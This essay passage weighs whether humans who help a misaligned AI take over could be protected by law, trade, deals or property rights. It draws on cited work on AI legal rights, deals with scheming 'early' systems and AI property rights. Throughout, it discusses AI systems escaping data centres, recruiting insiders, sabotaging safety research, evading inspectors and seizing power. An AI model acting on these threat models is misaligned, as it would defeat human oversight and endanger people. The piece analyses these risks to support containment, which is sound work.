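AI systems currently need people to act for them in law. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the law treats an AI system as its developer's property. It cannot own anything or make a contract that a court will enforce, and its owner can delete it or keep whatever it earns. A human helper could open a bank account for it, rent computers and set up a company. *Consider granting AIs freedom* predicts that AI systems with goals of their own will either escape from their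 developers' data centres or persuade people to grant them rights, including the right to own property. They would no longer need a human to sign for them if they got those rights, or if they controlled enough of a country to ignore its courts.

An employee of an AI company or a government could offer an AI system access. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* lists influencing employees and working with spies among the ways a misaligned system could make it more likely that a later system takes over. The insider's help could be decisive, but he can usually give it only once. After a system has copied itself to outside computers, it doesn't need his password again, so he has little left to withhold.

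Officials, army officers and other trusted people could also lend an AI system legitimacy by persuading others to obey it. Menelik seems to have kept King Tona as governor of Wolayta for this reason. The system would need such people for as long as it depended on the cooperation of many others and could not easily force them to cooperate. But this would protect very few people, since one governor can be enough for a whole province.

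Physical work would protect many more people. Somebody has to build power stations, repair servers and move chips. Salib and Goldstein think people are still far better than machines at handling awkward objects, such as laundry, but don't expect this to last long. The laundry robots they cite date from 2022 and 2024, so that example may already be out of date. They suggest people could keep an advantage for longer in work that needs a delicate touch, or in jobs where training data is hard to collect.

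Work done on a computer offers less security. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that gives AI agents real freelance projects. The test contains 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, and human judges compare each result with a paid professional's, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good.

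The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the test appeared in October 2025. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 per cent.

The top score therefore rose more than sixfold in about nine months. Fable 5 still fell short of the professional on more than four-fifths of the projects, and the test covers only remote work, not jobs such as wiring a data centre. But at this rate of improvement, a person with only design or programming skills to offer could hardly count on decades of protection. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that he thinks this leads to a point where "whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans."

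### Whether human work would stay valuable

People might still find work even if AI systems became better than them at everything, because of comparative advantage, which depends on what each party gives up to do a job. In Salib and Goldstein's example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but she would give up $500 of legal work. Betty, an accountant, needs a full hour and charges $300. Alice saves $200 by hiring Betty, even though Betty is slower.

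An AI system can copy itself, so it would not run short of time as Alice does. It would more likely run short of chips or electricity. People don't need AI chips to live, so if chips were scarce, the system might hire people to maintain its servers and save its computing for more valuable work. If energy were scarce, people would compete with the system for it. Salib and Goldstein accept that the system would then have a strong incentive to take over the power supply and let people starve.

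They also argue that a more capable AI system would gain more from trade, because its time would be worth more. This holds only if it improves faster at its main work than at the jobs it gives to people. If Alice learned to do her tax return in twelve minutes, she would give up only $200 of legal work to do it, and Betty would have to charge less than that. Betty also has to charge enough to eat. People need land, food and energy, and an AI system might have other uses for all three. Comparative advantage ensures that people could sell their work at some price, but that price may be too low to live on.

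People whose labour is valuable may still not be paid for it. Menelik's soldiers valued the labour of southern farmers highly and took it by force under the gabbar system. A stronger party that needs workers has a reason to keep them alive, but it might still prefer forced labour to wages.

Comparative advantage also gives junior partners no special protection. If human work stayed valuable, people who had refused to help the AI system would be as useful to it as those who had helped. Past help would not restore the value of human work if that value were lost.

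### What could enforce a promise

Salib and Goldstein model relations between people and misaligned AI systems under today's law as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. They chose these payoffs for illustration:

| | AI systems attack | AI systems leave people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI systems 0 |
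| **People leave AI systems alone** | People 0, AI systems 5,000 | 3,000 each |

A non-aggression treaty would not solve this, because no court would survive to punish the side that broke it. Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. People and AI systems could then make ordinary exchanges, such as computing time for a vaccine, and courts could enforce them one at a time. If an exchange is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 of them are worth slightly more than the 5,000 that a successful attack would bring, so both sides have a reason to keep trading.

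This works only if both sides expect the trade to last. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means counting later gains for less, and say that including it would generally just require more exchanges. But if each exchange has more than a 0.06 per cent chance of being the last, all future trade is worth less than 5,000 on average, and attacking is the better choice. If there is one exchange a day, an AI system that expects to need nothing from people after four years would do better to attack. Even when trade is worth more, each side should attack if it expects the other to.

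Some research links trade to peace. In one experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But Japan's dependence on American oil did not keep it at peace in 1941.

Growing AI strength would also weaken the other reason for peace, which is that war destroys resources. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. War would therefore be worth 40 per cent to each, and both should prefer a peaceful division that gives them more than that. If the AI side's chance of winning rose to 95 per cent, war would be worth 76 per cent to it, and people could keep at most 24 per cent without a fight. If the AI side could also win without destroying anything, people could keep at most 5 per cent.

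Salib and Goldstein agree that their plan would fail against an AI system that could win while losing almost nothing. To keep weaker systems from reaching that point, they would ban those systems from improving themselves without human oversight and from buying weapons or political influence. AI systems would also have to report how they used their computing power. The penalty for a violation would depend on how far it moved the system towards uncontrollable power, even if the violation had done no harm yet. Such penalties could deter only a system that already had property and rights to lose.

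They also suggest an emergency mechanism that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if AI systems attacked. The threat alone would make an attack less attractive, even if carrying it out saved no one. But the threat would become less believable as people came to depend on the same chips for medicine, transport and food.

Junior partners would be working against these protections, since an AI system trying to dispossess people would need help to get around the inspectors and disable the emergency mechanism. The courts could not secure the partners' reward, because they generally refuse to enforce contracts to commit crimes. A promise to spare somebody after a takeover also has the same weakness as the treaty not to attack.

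### Deals with misaligned AI systems

Redwood Research proposes making deals with misaligned AI systems while they are still too weak to take over. It calls them early schemers, meaning systems that secretly work against people but have at most about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control over the future. It doubts that a much stronger system would accept a deal, since it could try to take everything instead.

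Under such a deal, the system would reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research and report security holes. The company would pay a foundation whose trustees represented the system's interests. A third party would hold most of the money until people had better tools to judge whether the system had kept to the deal.

Neither side could fully trust the other. The company might refuse to pay once it had the information. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* adds that no company has the authority to promise an AI system a share of the future on behalf of humanity. Developers can also train a system to believe falsehoods, so it would have reason to suspect the deal was a test. AI systems, in turn, may act on different goals in different settings, and a promise made in one conversation might not affect what the same system did in another. Redwood Research hopes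 a system would keep its word partly because it could collect the money only if people stayed in control.

The *Taxonomy* therefore prefers quick, irreversible payments for things that people can check immediately, such as evidence of sabotage. A human helping an AI system could likewise ask it for money in advance. But the system can't hand over future safety in advance, and the money would be worth little if the system could later seize it.

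Redwood Research also considers whether an early AI system might help a later, stronger one take over in the hope of a reward. Redwood thinks the early system would usually do better to make a deal with people. The later system doesn't exist yet, so it cannot agree to anything, and it may turn out to have different goals.

A human helper could negotiate with an existing AI system, but a newer model might replace that system within a year and have no more reason to keep the old one's promises than Haile Selassie had to keep Menelik's.

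### A law against seizure

AI systems might have reasons to leave people's property alone even if people did no useful work. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi imagines many AI systems that own property, trade with each other and rely on the law to protect what they own. If some of them seized everything people owned, the others would learn that any owner could lose everything, including themselves, and they would have less reason to invest.

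He compares this to Alaska, whose property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution and divide that property among themselves, but people everywhere would then stop trusting that their own property was safe. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, he says that after the Bolsheviks confiscated most of Russia's land and factories, industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. The civil war must have caused part of this collapse, but other attempts to abolish property have also gone very badly.

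The interviewer, Daniel Filan, replied that AI systems could adopt a narrower rule and take property only from those who produced nothing. Assadi answered that most AI systems would expect newer ones to make them obsolete eventually, so this rule would threaten them too. Weaker systems might also refuse to work for the strongest ones if the strongest ones robbed people. Filan pointed out that the strongest systems could take the weaker ones' computers and run copies of themselves on them, which would make seizure more tempting than it is among humans.

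AI systems could also agree on a law that protected all of them, including the obsolete ones, but not people. The fear of becoming obsolete would then give them no reason to protect people. Assadi doubts that they would exclude people in this way. He notes that most divisions between groups don't lead to war, and that AI systems and people might form mixed alliances. In his view, denying rights to AI systems would make conflict between them and people more likely, because all AI systems would then share a grievance.

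The history of conquest suggests that a law protecting only some people can work quite well for the people it covers. European governments generally respected each other's sovereignty while they divided Africa, and property in London and Paris stayed secure. In Menelik's empire, northern farmers kept their land rights while southern farmers became gabbar.

Assadi rightly notes that conquerors seldom took everything, and that some Indian royal houses kept their lands under British rule until 1948. He regards the American government's removal of the Cherokee in the 1830s as a damaging mistake, because it made other tribes distrust American offers. But white Americans kept buying land and building businesses after the Cherokee lost theirs, because they could see that they were not next. The *Taxonomy* similarly argues that people might respect only human property, because seeing an AI system's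 money seized would not make them fear for their own.

The number of AI systems matters too. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of their one to three smartest models, about ten minds might decide almost everything. Ten parties could agree to exclude people more easily than thousands could. Assadi's argument also requires fairly slow progress, so that AI systems come to rely on existing property law before they become strong enough to replace it. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software, at only 5 to 10 per cent.

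Even a law that included people might not protect them for long. In the Future of Life Institute's *How humans could lose power without an AI takeover*, the computer scientist David Duvenaud discusses how property rights could erode gradually. A government that no longer needed human workers could tax their savings heavily without seizing their homes.

Assadi's law would protect people best if nobody had broken it yet. Junior partners would be helping an AI system take other people's property, which would help establish that AI systems are allowed to take property from people.

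### Agreeing not to join

People could instead balance against an expanding AI system by agreeing not to help it. In the worked model, this succeeds only while the weaker parties can together hold off the strongest one, so they would have to agree early.

An AI system's chance of escaping would also depend on how many helpers it needed. Suppose 100 employees each have a password that would let it escape, and each has a 1 per cent chance of giving in. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them refuse is only about 37 per cent. If the company divides them into 50 pairs and requires both members to approve access, the chance that the system stays contained rises to about 99.5 per cent. The real figure would be lower, because colleagues influence each other and the system could work on both members of a pair, but this rule would still be far more effective than asking employees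 to promise not to help.

If the system needed thousands of technicians, a few deserters would not be enough. But each technician might expect others to take the job anyway and see no point in turning down the wages. Governments would face the same temptation if they suspected their rivals of secretly accepting an AI system's help.

An agreement would therefore need a way to detect and punish helpers. Governments could inspect each other's large data centres and protect employees who reported an approach from an AI system, even if they had at first gone along with it. They would also have to give people a reason to defend the existing order, since those who had lost their incomes to AI might feel as little loyalty to it as the Ilchinhoe's members felt to Korea's. The agreement would also have to limit the growth of AI systems, as Salib and Goldstein's ban on unsupervised self-improvement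 is meant to do, because otherwise even a complete refusal to help them would only delay the outcome.

If people could still stop the AI system by refusing to help it, nearly everyone would do better by refusing, including those it had offered to spare. If it was going to win anyway, a helper might be better off than his neighbours for a time. That could be enough for an old man, but a thirty-year-old programmer would need the AI system to keep its word for another fifty years.

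An early AI system that expects a stronger successor with different goals is itself a weaker party, so it might join people in balancing against that successor, and Redwood Research's deals would give it a reason to do so. People would not have to trust it completely. If it reported a security hole, for example, engineers could check whether the hole was there and close it before a stronger system used it.
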